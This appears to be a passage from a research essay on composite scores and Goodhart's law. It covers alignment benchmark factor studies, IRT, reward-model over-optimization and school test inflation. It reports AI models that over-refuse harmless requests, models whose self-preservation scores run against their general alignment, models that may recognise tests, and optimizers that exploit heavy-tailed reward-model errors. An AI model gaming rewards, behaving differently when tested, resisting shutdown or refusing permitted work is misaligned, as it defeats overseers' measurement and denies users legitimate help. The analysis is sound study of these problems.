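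Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, much as Thomson's independent bonds can produce what looks like a general ability. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

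This hardly matters for comparing models on the kinds of tasks the benchmarks cover, but it matters a lot for predicting how a model will do on a task no developer has worked on. A composite should predict performance on such a task well in a deep world and poorly in a contingent one.

### One factor in 37 behaviors

Petrova and Burden looked for a similar factor in alignment, meaning how well a model behaves under pressure to misbehave. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as honesty, protecting privacy and accepting correction. In one scenario, a user asks for password tips and gradually moves on to asking about breaking into someone else's account. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

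The correlations between behaviors averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%, and parallel analysis kept just the first. Petrova and Burden also cite a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency) of 0.978 as a sign that the behaviors reflect one construct. But alpha rises with the number of metrics. With 37 behaviors, an average correlation of just 0.2 would give an alpha of 0.90.

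Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, at −0.113. This means that generally well-behaved models did slightly worse on self-preservation, because higher scores indicate less of it. In one scenario, for example, a model gets a 5 if it supports keeping its kill switch. Petrova and Burden interpret the loading the opposite way, to mean that models with better general alignment show less self-preservation. With 24 models, however, a loading needs to be about 0.4 in either direction to be clearly different from zero, so the data are consistent with no relationship.

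### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Other researchers doubt that safety is a single quality. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that safety benchmarks cover varied kinds of harm "rather than a unified latent competence". *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks.

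Item response theory estimates a test-taker's ability from the answers to individual questions, which it calls items. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the probability that a model passes an item is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 88% of the time on an item with a discrimination of 2, but only 62% of the time on an item with a discrimination of 0.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks, as a summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes.

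Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but the only result they consider robust is that at least two factors are needed.

The third factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. AdvBench and Health-ORSC contribute most to it, and they are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which checks answers for set phrases. "Contextual harm" is also an odd name for the factor, because AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests.

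Refusal strictness has a clearer meaning. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which score models higher for refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which scores models higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

The average correlation among these three benchmarks is −0.18. Reversing the scores on OR-Bench-Hard raises it to 0.78, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a short test could then recover the composite much more accurately. But the reversed composite gives models credit for refusing harmless requests. It measures strictness consistently, but it is a poor measure of what most users want, which is a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Since the target quality includes both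 abilities, both belong in the bundle with their original signs, even if their scores correlate poorly.

Even a single benchmark can measure several qualities. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests explains the results of 81 AI models. On three of the four datasets they considered, the models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyze. On the fourth, HarmBench, a statistical model with three factors predicted withheld results better than any with one factor. The three factors corresponded to direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material.

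The factors for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785, and the copyright factor correlated less with both, at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorized it. Without the copyright items, two factors still predicted slightly better than one. Since all three factors correlate positively, a broad tendency to refuse could still explain much of the score.

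Stewart and colleagues also tested for measurement invariance between developers. Among models with the same overall score, those from OpenAI and Anthropic differed on 13 of the 398 items. When the researchers instead matched models on their scores for each of the three kinds of request separately, only one item still differed. Much of the apparent difference between developers could therefore come from combining unlike items into one score, though matching within each kind of request could also hide real differences.

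Item response theory can also reveal when a model's answers don't fit its estimated ability, for example because it fails easy items and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. When they gave this instruction for only some of the HarmBench items, the method detected at least 90% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When they gave it for every item, the method detected only 35%, because a model that is more cautious throughout looks just like a stricter model. Comparing the model's result with its earlier scores caught 84% of these cases.

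### Why the alignment studies disagree

| | Petrova and Burden | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the factor analysis | 24 | 134 |
| Metrics | 37 behaviors | 8 benchmarks |
| Scoring | One judge | Each benchmark's own method |
| Separate test of over-refusal | No | Yes |
| Variance explained by one factor | 60% | 47% |
| Added by a second factor | 8 points | 22 points |

The difference between 60% and 47% is smaller than it looks, because Petrova and Burden used principal component analysis, which gives larger shares than the factor analysis that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used. The more important difference is in the remaining variance, which is scattered over many small components in the 37 behaviors, whereas in the eight benchmarks a second factor explains a large part of it.

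Neither study tested why their results differ, so these explanations are inferences. The most obvious one is that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included an over-refusal test, but this explains only part of the difference. A strict model can do well on most of the other study's 37 behaviors, none of which is specifically about answering harmless requests. Adding such a behavior would probably produce some negative correlations, but not necessarily another factor, because a single factor can load positively on some metrics and negatively on others. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single factor to all their items, HarmBench loaded at +0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64.

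The choice of the other metrics probably affects the number of factors more. Many of the 37 behaviors are closely related, such as honesty, deception, strategic deception and lying by omission. Deception and strategic deception correlated at 0.93. A set of metrics with many near-duplicates will have a large first component even if alignment as a whole has several dimensions. The eight benchmarks also include several near-duplicates, but one of them, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, which has little to do with refusing.

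The two studies also tested different models. Petrova and Burden tested well-known models from nine developers, and the closed models scored 0.65 points higher on average than the open ones. If some developers invest heavily in all aspects of alignment and others in none, the behaviors will correlate even if each needs separate work. Petrova and Burden mention this possibility, which is the contingent world again, with safety training in place of capability training. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included many small and specialized models, whose developers may have worked on refusals without working on truthfulness.

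Having fewer models than behaviors makes it hard to find smaller factors. In random data of the same shape as Petrova and Burden's, the largest component can explain 14% of the variance by chance. Their general factor explains far more than that, so the small sample can't account for it. But a second factor that explains 8% of the variance could be real and still fall below that 14% threshold. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their factor structure may not be stable.

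Using one judge for every behavior could add shared error. Ordinary halo is limited because the judge scored each conversation separately, without having to remember how the model had behaved in others. But if the judge gives higher scores to a certain style, such as careful and polite explanations, models that write this way will score higher on every behavior. Petrova and Burden checked the judge against people on 50 conversations and found a correlation of 0.84. Two judges from other developers also ranked conversations similarly, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.77. These checks make a large distortion less likely, but people and the other judges may favor the same style. The judge and the people also rarely agreed on which faults a model had shown, even when they gave similar scores.

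These explanations could be tested fairly easily. Assigning a different judge to each behavior would show how much of the correlation comes from the shared judge, and adding harmless requests that look harmful would show whether strictness raises a system's score on the general factor.

### Safety scores that reflect capability

A common factor in safety scores could also be general capability. Ren and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability, as Petrova and Burden recount. TruthfulQA is an example, since a model has to know the right answer to give it. A developer could therefore train a more capable model, do no new work on safety, and still report progress on safety. One exception is MACHIAVELLI, which tests for unethical and power-seeking behavior in text-based games. Its scores correlated negatively with capability.

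Newer evidence is also mixed. The MASK benchmark measures honesty separately from accuracy, so a sincerely mistaken model doesn't count as lying. Petrova and Burden report that honesty measured this way doesn't correlate with general capability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between refusal strictness and their truthfulness factor, which includes TruthfulQA. If TruthfulQA still mostly reflects capability, more capable models were not much stricter or more lenient than others, but the study didn't measure capability directly.

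Petrova and Burden found that their general alignment factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 models, so capability statistically accounts for about half of the factor's variance. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.88. If it is 0.72, and if capability relates to the behaviors only through the general factor, the average correlation between two behaviors would fall from 0.54 to about 0.36 among equally capable models, which is still a clear positive manifold.

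The link with capability could have several causes. More capable models may understand better what a scenario requires, in which case their higher scores reflect better behavior. They may also be better at recognizing a test, in which case their higher scores may not carry over to ordinary use. Or the developers with the most money may spend more on both capability and safety. Comparing equally capable models that received different amounts of safety training would help separate the effect of spending from the other two.

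## What does hard selection on a good composite do?

Hard selection on a good composite usually raises quality, though by less than it raises the score. It can stop working or backfire if very large errors are too common, if poor candidates get the largest errors, or if the composite leaves out something that competes with what it includes.

The standard way to study this is to treat a composite *M* as the sum of the target quality *G* and an error:

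*M* = *G* + error

The error includes any shared error that averaging didn't remove. Selecting harder means raising the cutoff on *M*, and we want to know how that changes the average *G* of the candidates who remain.

### Normal errors

Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the composite correlates with quality at 0.9. About 1 essay in 740 is at least 3 standard deviations above average on the composite. An essay that scores exactly 3 is on average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 standard deviations above average on quality, and the remaining 0.3 is luck. About 95% of essays with this score lie between 1.8 and 3.6 on quality. Average quality is 0.9 times the score at every score, so a higher cutoff always gives better essays on average.

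The top scorer is often not the best essay, though. Among 1,000 essays, the top scorer is on average 2.9 standard deviations above the mean in quality, while the best essay is 3.2 above. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 people are 3 above. The most conscientious of the 10 will typically be about 1.5 above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group.

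Composites work the same way, with quality in place of intelligence and error in place of conscientiousness. The highest score tends to go to a very good essay when error happened to raise its score. Lewis notes that the top scorer is still the best bet, because nobody knows which of the others is better.

As with mental tests, selecting a narrow range lowers correlations. In the example, the correlation between the composite and quality falls from 0.9 among all essays to 0.54 among the top 1%. Someone who looked only at the top 1% might conclude that the composite had failed, although these essays average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign because quality keeps improving as the cutoff rises, even though the correlation goes to zero.

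Hard selection on a composite can even make the separate metrics correlate negatively among the selected candidates. A comment on Lewis's essay gives the example of schools whose students all have about the same total SAT score. Within such a school, mathematics and verbal scores correlate negatively, because a student who is weaker in one must be stronger in the other to get in. A negative correlation among selected candidates is therefore poor evidence that the metrics measure different things.

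### Very large errors

Now suppose that the software that adds up the marks malfunctions on one essay in 10,000 and raises its composite by 10 standard deviations of quality. The correlation between composite and quality falls only from 0.900 to 0.896. Among 100,000 essays, about ten will have this error. If a teacher selects the top 1,000, their average quality falls only from 2.40 to 2.38 standard deviations above the mean. But a teacher who selects the top ten gets almost entirely essays with inflated composites, which are of average quality. Without the malfunction, the top ten would have averaged 3.6 standard deviations above the mean.

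Some errors produce such outliers on every scale. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Under a normal distribution, errors above 6 standard deviations are more than a million times rarer than errors above 3. Under a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, errors above twice a given size are always rarer by the same factor, which may be as small as six.

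El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what this does to selection. In one of their models, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law. The table compares normal errors with power-law errors of this kind, for composites that both correlate with quality at 0.9:

| Candidates selected | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, power-law errors |
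|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.63 |

The two composites are equally good for choosing the top tenth, but selecting more strictly than that on the second one makes the results worse. To score 2, a perfect candidate needs an error of 1 and a worthless candidate needs an error of 2, which is only about six times rarer. To score 100, they need errors of 99 and 100, which are almost equally likely. An extremely high score is therefore almost no evidence of quality, and the average quality of those selected returns to 0.5.

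El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, for a correlation of *ρ*, the selected share of candidates shouldn't be smaller than √(1/*ρ*² − 1). This limit is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is often too cautious. In the table, quality peaks when around the top 10% are selected. In another of their examples, where quality also follows a power law, the harm begins only at about one candidate in four million, although the rule sets the limit at one in 256. If the tail of quality is heavier than the tail of the error, the composite becomes an excellent guide at the very top. This could be true in fields where the best work is vastly better than good work.

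*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general conditions, again for errors that are independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the selected candidates eventually returns to that of the whole population. If instead the error's tail is very light and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. A tail counts as very light if the chance of exceeding *t* + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding *t*, goes to zero as *t* grows. Normal errors meet this condition. Exponential errors narrowly fail it, and in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model with such errors, quality rises to a plateau.

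Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several metrics as a possible remedy, but leave it to future work. If five metrics have independent power-law errors like those in the table, a very large error is about eleven times rarer in their plain average than in a single metric. But one wildly wrong metric can still pull up the whole average, so averaging moves the turning point to a higher cutoff but doesn't remove it.

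It is hard to know how heavy the tails are in practice, because the largest errors are rare. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the models' errors are too. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models overrated. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that quality fell when they optimized hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors depend on quality.

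### Errors that depend on quality

If quality and error are jointly normal, dependence between them does little harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that quality still rises in proportion to the cutoff, and the dependence changes only how fast it rises. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.25. If the two are independent, quality accounts for 80% of a very high score. If better essays tend to get larger errors, with a covariance of 0.25, that share falls to 71%.

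Outside this case, light-tailed errors can also be a problem. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the composite is exactly right for essays more than 1 standard deviation from average quality, but has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But extreme scores come almost entirely from middling essays, so however high the cutoff, the selected essays can't average more than 1 standard deviation above the overall average in quality.

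The worst case is when the error has the heaviest tails for bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet harder selection makes quality fall without limit. Something like this could happen with a judge that grades sensible answers consistently but occasionally gives top marks to nonsense.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a content recommender whose designer underestimates how much past recommendations shape what the user wants next. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the designer's estimate of user satisfaction had a 0.8 correlation with true satisfaction. But the setting with the highest estimate had a true value of only 986, while the highest true value among the settings was 56,539.

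### What the composite leaves out

Selection can also fail without random error when the composite omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value. More of each is always better, but increasing any of them uses up a shared, limited resource, and each has a minimum. An optimizer maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

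If this process settles, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose a student's essays get marks for clarity but not for originality. If the student still spends some effort on originality, moving a little of it to clarity would raise the marks, so they aren't yet as high as possible. The same argument applies to any unlisted attribute, however many others the composite includes, so a longer list leaves out fewer attributes but doesn't stop the remaining ones from falling to their minimum.

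In one example, a recommender system's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, total value rose at first and then fell, and the eventual loss occurred for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

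Whether the final state is worse than the starting point is a separate question. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer it using a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or very bad. If this holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually does arbitrarily large harm, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough.

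In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. Neth considers a world with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Its value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can't exceed 20. Maximizing happiness alone leads to a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, which is a loss for a world that starts with 3 of each but a gain for one that starts with 2 of each. Compactness is too weak to explain the difference, because it holds in both cases. It is also too strong, because it excludes any world with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail there too.

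Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, under which maximizing the proxy always ends in a loss. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and if every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but people can use it in practice by asking, for each thing a composite omits, whether they would accept having as little of it as possible in exchange for the best achievable scores on everything else.

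The result also depends on the assumption that listed and unlisted attributes only compete. If careful thinking makes essays clearer as well as more original, a student who neglects it will lose marks for clarity, so students will still do some careful thinking even though nobody marks it. The model rules this out, because reducing an unlisted attribute never makes a listed one harder to achieve. The model also describes only the end of the process, so it doesn't show how much optimization is safe.

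Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the optimizer holds every unlisted attribute constant. Designers can also keep changing the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. Neth replies that both remedies require measuring the things that were too hard to measure originally. An easier approach is to stop when things start getting worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even that can be difficult if the harm takes time to appear.

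### Why early success can mislead

A correlation describes the sampled candidates or behaviors, and optimization moves away from them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how optimization can then go from improving the true reward to reducing it. The paper represents each way of behaving as a point in a space whose flat walls mark the limits of what is possible. The true reward rises in one direction and the proxy reward in another, and the angle between these directions measures how much the two rewards differ.

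If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving through this space in the proxy's direction raises both until the path hits a wall. The path then follows the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward. In two dimensions, with an angle of 26 degrees (whose cosine is 0.9), the true reward falls along walls within a 26-degree range of orientations out of 180. Each further wall may also lower the true reward, and the risk grows because the path turns further from the proxy's direction. The shared resource in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is such a wall, because listed attributes can improve without reducing the others only while some of the resource is unused.

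Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, such as grids in which an agent walks to a goal. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rewards were random, so the figure is not an estimate for real systems, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often causes no such drop.

They also derived a rule for when to stop. It divides the rate at which the proxy is rising by the rate at which it would rise if the path could go straight in the proxy's direction. With an angle of 26 degrees, the rule says to stop when this ratio falls below sin 26°, or 0.44. The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average because it stops as soon as harm is possible. To use it, people would also have to estimate an upper limit on the angle.

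### Staying close to the starting point

To keep the trained model close to the starting model, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give each of its answers than the starting model was. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't work reliably if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model gives an answer that the reward model overrates by at least 1,000 points once in a billion times. If training raises this to once in a thousand, the average reward rises by at least 1 point, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. With rarer and larger errors, the same gain in reward requires even less divergence. The trained model can therefore earn a very high reward while the KL divergence stays small, and its answers may be no better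 on average.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of the relative change in each probability. It is about 1,000 in the example above, so this penalty is far harder to evade. They prove that optimizing a proxy with such a penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a higher correlation allows a weaker penalty.

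A version of the argument fits in a few lines. Measure the composite and quality in standard deviations at the starting point, where they correlate at *r*. The composite then equals *r* × quality plus a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). A change with a chi-squared divergence of *D* can raise the average of anything by at most √*D* of its standard deviations. Any gain in the composite beyond what the remainder can supply must come from quality, so

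gain in quality ≥ (gain in composite − √(1 − *r*²) × √*D*) / *r*

This also applies to selection. Selecting the top tenth makes each chosen candidate ten times as common, so *D* = 9. If the composite is normally distributed, its average rises by 1.75. With a correlation of 0.9, quality must then rise by at least (1.75 − 0.44 × 3) / 0.9, or about 0.5, however the errors are distributed. For the top 1%, *D* is 99 and the composite rises by 2.67, but errors alone could raise it by as much as 4.3, so quality is not guaranteed to improve. A correlation of 0.9 therefore justifies moderate selection, but hard selection also requires knowing something about the errors.

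Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend penalizing changes in the situations a system ends up in, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations, as when a slight change in steering puts a car in a ditch. In their experiments, this kind of penalty improved the true reward in every environment, and the chi-squared version often did better than the KL version. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* goes further and trains the system against the worst proxy that has a given correlation with the true reward, so that success depends less on the choice of proxy.

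The same inequality prevents quality from rising by more than √*D* of its standard deviations, so a penalty strict enough to make a weak proxy safe also keeps a mediocre starting model from improving much.

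## When is improving cheaper than gaming every metric?

Improving takes less effort than gaming every metric when improvement raises many metrics at once and each available trick raises only a few. The error in a composite score then depends partly on how students, schools and AI developers choose to raise their scores.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a school grades pupils on the average of several tests. Learning the material takes 6 hours and raises every score by one point. Cramming for one test takes 2 hours and raises only that score by one point. There may also be a shortcut, such as finding and memorizing a leaked answer key for all the tests, which takes 3 hours and raises every score by one point. Raising the average by one point then takes this many hours:

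| Number of tests | Learning | Cramming for every test | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 3 |

Cramming takes less effort than learning when there are two tests, but more when there are four. The shortcut takes less effort than learning however many tests there are. Adding metrics therefore deters tricks that work on only one metric, but not tricks that work on all of them.

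A long list of metrics can also give less protection against gaming than it seems to. An hour of learning adds a sixth of a point to the composite, and an hour of cramming for a test adds half of that test's weight. Cramming for a test therefore raises the composite more than learning does whenever that test has more than a third of the total weight, even if there are ten tests. Near-duplicate tests cause a similar problem. If four tests form two pairs, and cramming for one test in a pair also raises the other, then raising all four scores takes only 4 hours of cramming.

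### Scoring rules that make studying pay

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when an evaluator who sees only the metrics can get people to put in the right kind of effort. In its classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Studying improves both, cheating improves only the test, and copying answers from the internet improves only the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Each trick raises one score faster than studying does, but matching an hour of studying on both scores takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying, so the teacher can make studying the better choice.

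The teacher still has to balance the weights. If scores rise in proportion to effort, the test has to count for between one third and two thirds of the grade for studying to remain the fastest way to raise it. At 80%, an hour of cheating would add 2.4 points to the grade, while an hour of studying would add only 2. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour to their scores, 48 minutes split evenly between them would raise the grade as much as an hour of studying, whatever the weights.

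Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same comparison settles the question in general. It compares the effort taken by the activity that the evaluator wants to encourage with the least effort other activities would need to do at least as well on every metric. If the other activities need less, people will avoid the encouraged activity under any rule that rewards higher scores. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the metrics makes it a best choice. A more complicated formula therefore can't succeed where every weighted sum fails, unless it sometimes penalizes higher scores. Diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

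This result also shows what it would take to defeat the leaked answer key. Suppose the school adds an oral exam that the key doesn't help with. A pupil can match 6 hours of learning with the 3-hour shortcut and 2 hours of cramming for the oral exam, so learning still loses under any weights. With two separate oral exams, matching it takes 7 hours, and some weights favor learning. Those weights must give the two exams at least half of the total between them and neither more than a third. If the exams were two of ten equally weighted tests, they would carry only a fifth of the weight, and pupils would still use the key.

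In practice, an evaluator may not know how much effort improving and gaming take, and this differs from person to person. With four equally weighted tests and no shortcut, a pupil who can learn the material in 6 hours will learn it, but one who needs 12 hours will cram. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that people know the scoring rule and respond optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops the assumption of full knowledge and studies people who want a reasonably high chance of passing, which matters when the metrics are hidden.

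### Valuable work that no metric captures

So far, learning has raised every metric, but some valuable work raises none. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider teachers who teach both basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which the tests don't measure. The teachers do some of both without a bonus. A bonus for test scores makes them teach more basic skills, but if the two tasks compete for their time and energy, they will teach less of the other. If the scores measure the teaching of basic skills without error, the best bonus is

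bonus = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills, *B*₂ is the value of the same amount of teaching of higher-order thinking, and *s* is how much of the latter teachers give up for each unit of the former. With *B*₁ = 10, *B*₂ = 8 and *s* = 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If higher-order thinking is worth 20, the best bonus is zero, even though basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. If the two tasks help each other, *s* is negative and the bonus should be more than 10. Noisy scores call for a weaker bonus, because teachers who dislike risk want compensation for it.

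Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the work is careful. They assume that careless work is worthless, that both kinds of effort are equally tiring, and that the contractor is content to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Even the smallest bonus for finishing on time then moves all the contractor's effort to speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage and ask for a sensible balance. The result is this extreme because the contractor in the model doesn't mind how the effort is divided, whereas one who takes pride in careful work would ignore a small bonus.

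The theory also suggests dividing jobs according to how easy the work is to measure. One teacher could teach basic skills with a bonus for test scores, and another could teach higher-order thinking for a fixed salary. Then the bonus wouldn't draw effort away from teaching higher-order thinking.

### School tests with and without stakes

American schools offer a good test of these ideas. States use their own tests to hold schools accountable, so schools have a reason to raise those scores. The federal government tests a sample of pupils in every state through the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Schools gain little from raising NAEP scores, so NAEP can serve as a held-out metric.

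In the 1990s, Kentucky introduced a demanding state test called KIRIS. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reports gains in all subjects in elementary, middle and high schools. But the teachers surveyed in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

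In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Koretz and Barron then examined how much of the improvement was real. Between 1992 and 1996, mathematics scores rose about four times as much on KIRIS as on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading, KIRIS scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP scores didn't rise at all.

*Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that Kentucky's NAEP results later improved, with fourth-graders reading better in 1998 than in 1994. The gain had been in doubt because the state had excluded some pupils with disabilities from the test. A researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as originally reported. Kentucky's schools may therefore have improved, but more slowly than KIRIS suggested.

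A gap between gains on two tests doesn't prove that schools gamed one of them. The educational testing research center CRESST (2003) points out that even meaningful gains carry over only partly to a test with a different purpose, so this comparison is useful only when the gap is very large. The gap was that large in fourth-grade reading in Kentucky. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reports that Texas also improved substantially more on its own test than on NAEP during the 1990s, though it criticizes the research behind that comparison.

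More recent gaps are much smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the change across the pandemic. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, which is about a fifteenth of the gap in Kentucky's early reading scores. Two earlier studies it cites found 0.08. A gap that grew by 0.05 every two years would reach a quarter of a standard deviation in ten years, but states often change their tests before then. Some of the gap may also reflect real progress on material that only the state tests cover.

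The state tests remained informative despite this bias. *Two Watches* reports in its abstract that true changes on the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015. Its introduction gives 0.6 to 0.9, depending on how much error the state trends contain. States that improved more on their own tests therefore tended to improve more on NAEP. NAEP tests far fewer pupils, and its two-year changes have a reliability of only 0.49, so about half of their variance is noise. In some cases, an estimate based on state scores was closer to the true change on NAEP than NAEP's own measured change.

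Researchers also disagree about how schools inflate their scores. An article in the Nonpartisan Education Review disputes Koretz's account, blaming lax test security and arguing that experiments on coaching find only modest effects. If teachers are coaching pupils for particular question types, varying the questions and adding tests should help. If teachers have seen the questions in advance, they can do the same with every test that has equally poor security, so the state needs to protect the questions instead.

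### Does practice on tests raise general ability?

If practice raised the general factor behind intelligence tests, often called *g*, scores should rise most on the tests that depend most on *g*, which are said to have high *g* loadings. In *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), te Nijenhuis and colleagues combined 64 studies in which people took a set of tests twice. After correcting for statistical artifacts, they found a correlation of −1.00 between a test's *g* loading and its score gain, meaning that the tests that depended most on *g* gained the least. They concluded that the gains contained no *g*.

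That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation depends on which tests gain more, not on how much the general factor rises. Suppose practice raises *g* by 0.2 standard deviations, so a test with a loading of 0.8 gains 0.16 and one with a loading of 0.4 gains 0.08. Familiarity adds another 0.10 to the first test and 0.30 to the second, for totals of 0.26 and 0.38. If the gain from familiarity falls linearly as loadings rise, the correlation across tests is exactly −1, even though *g* has risen. The result does show that something other than *g* contributed to the gains.

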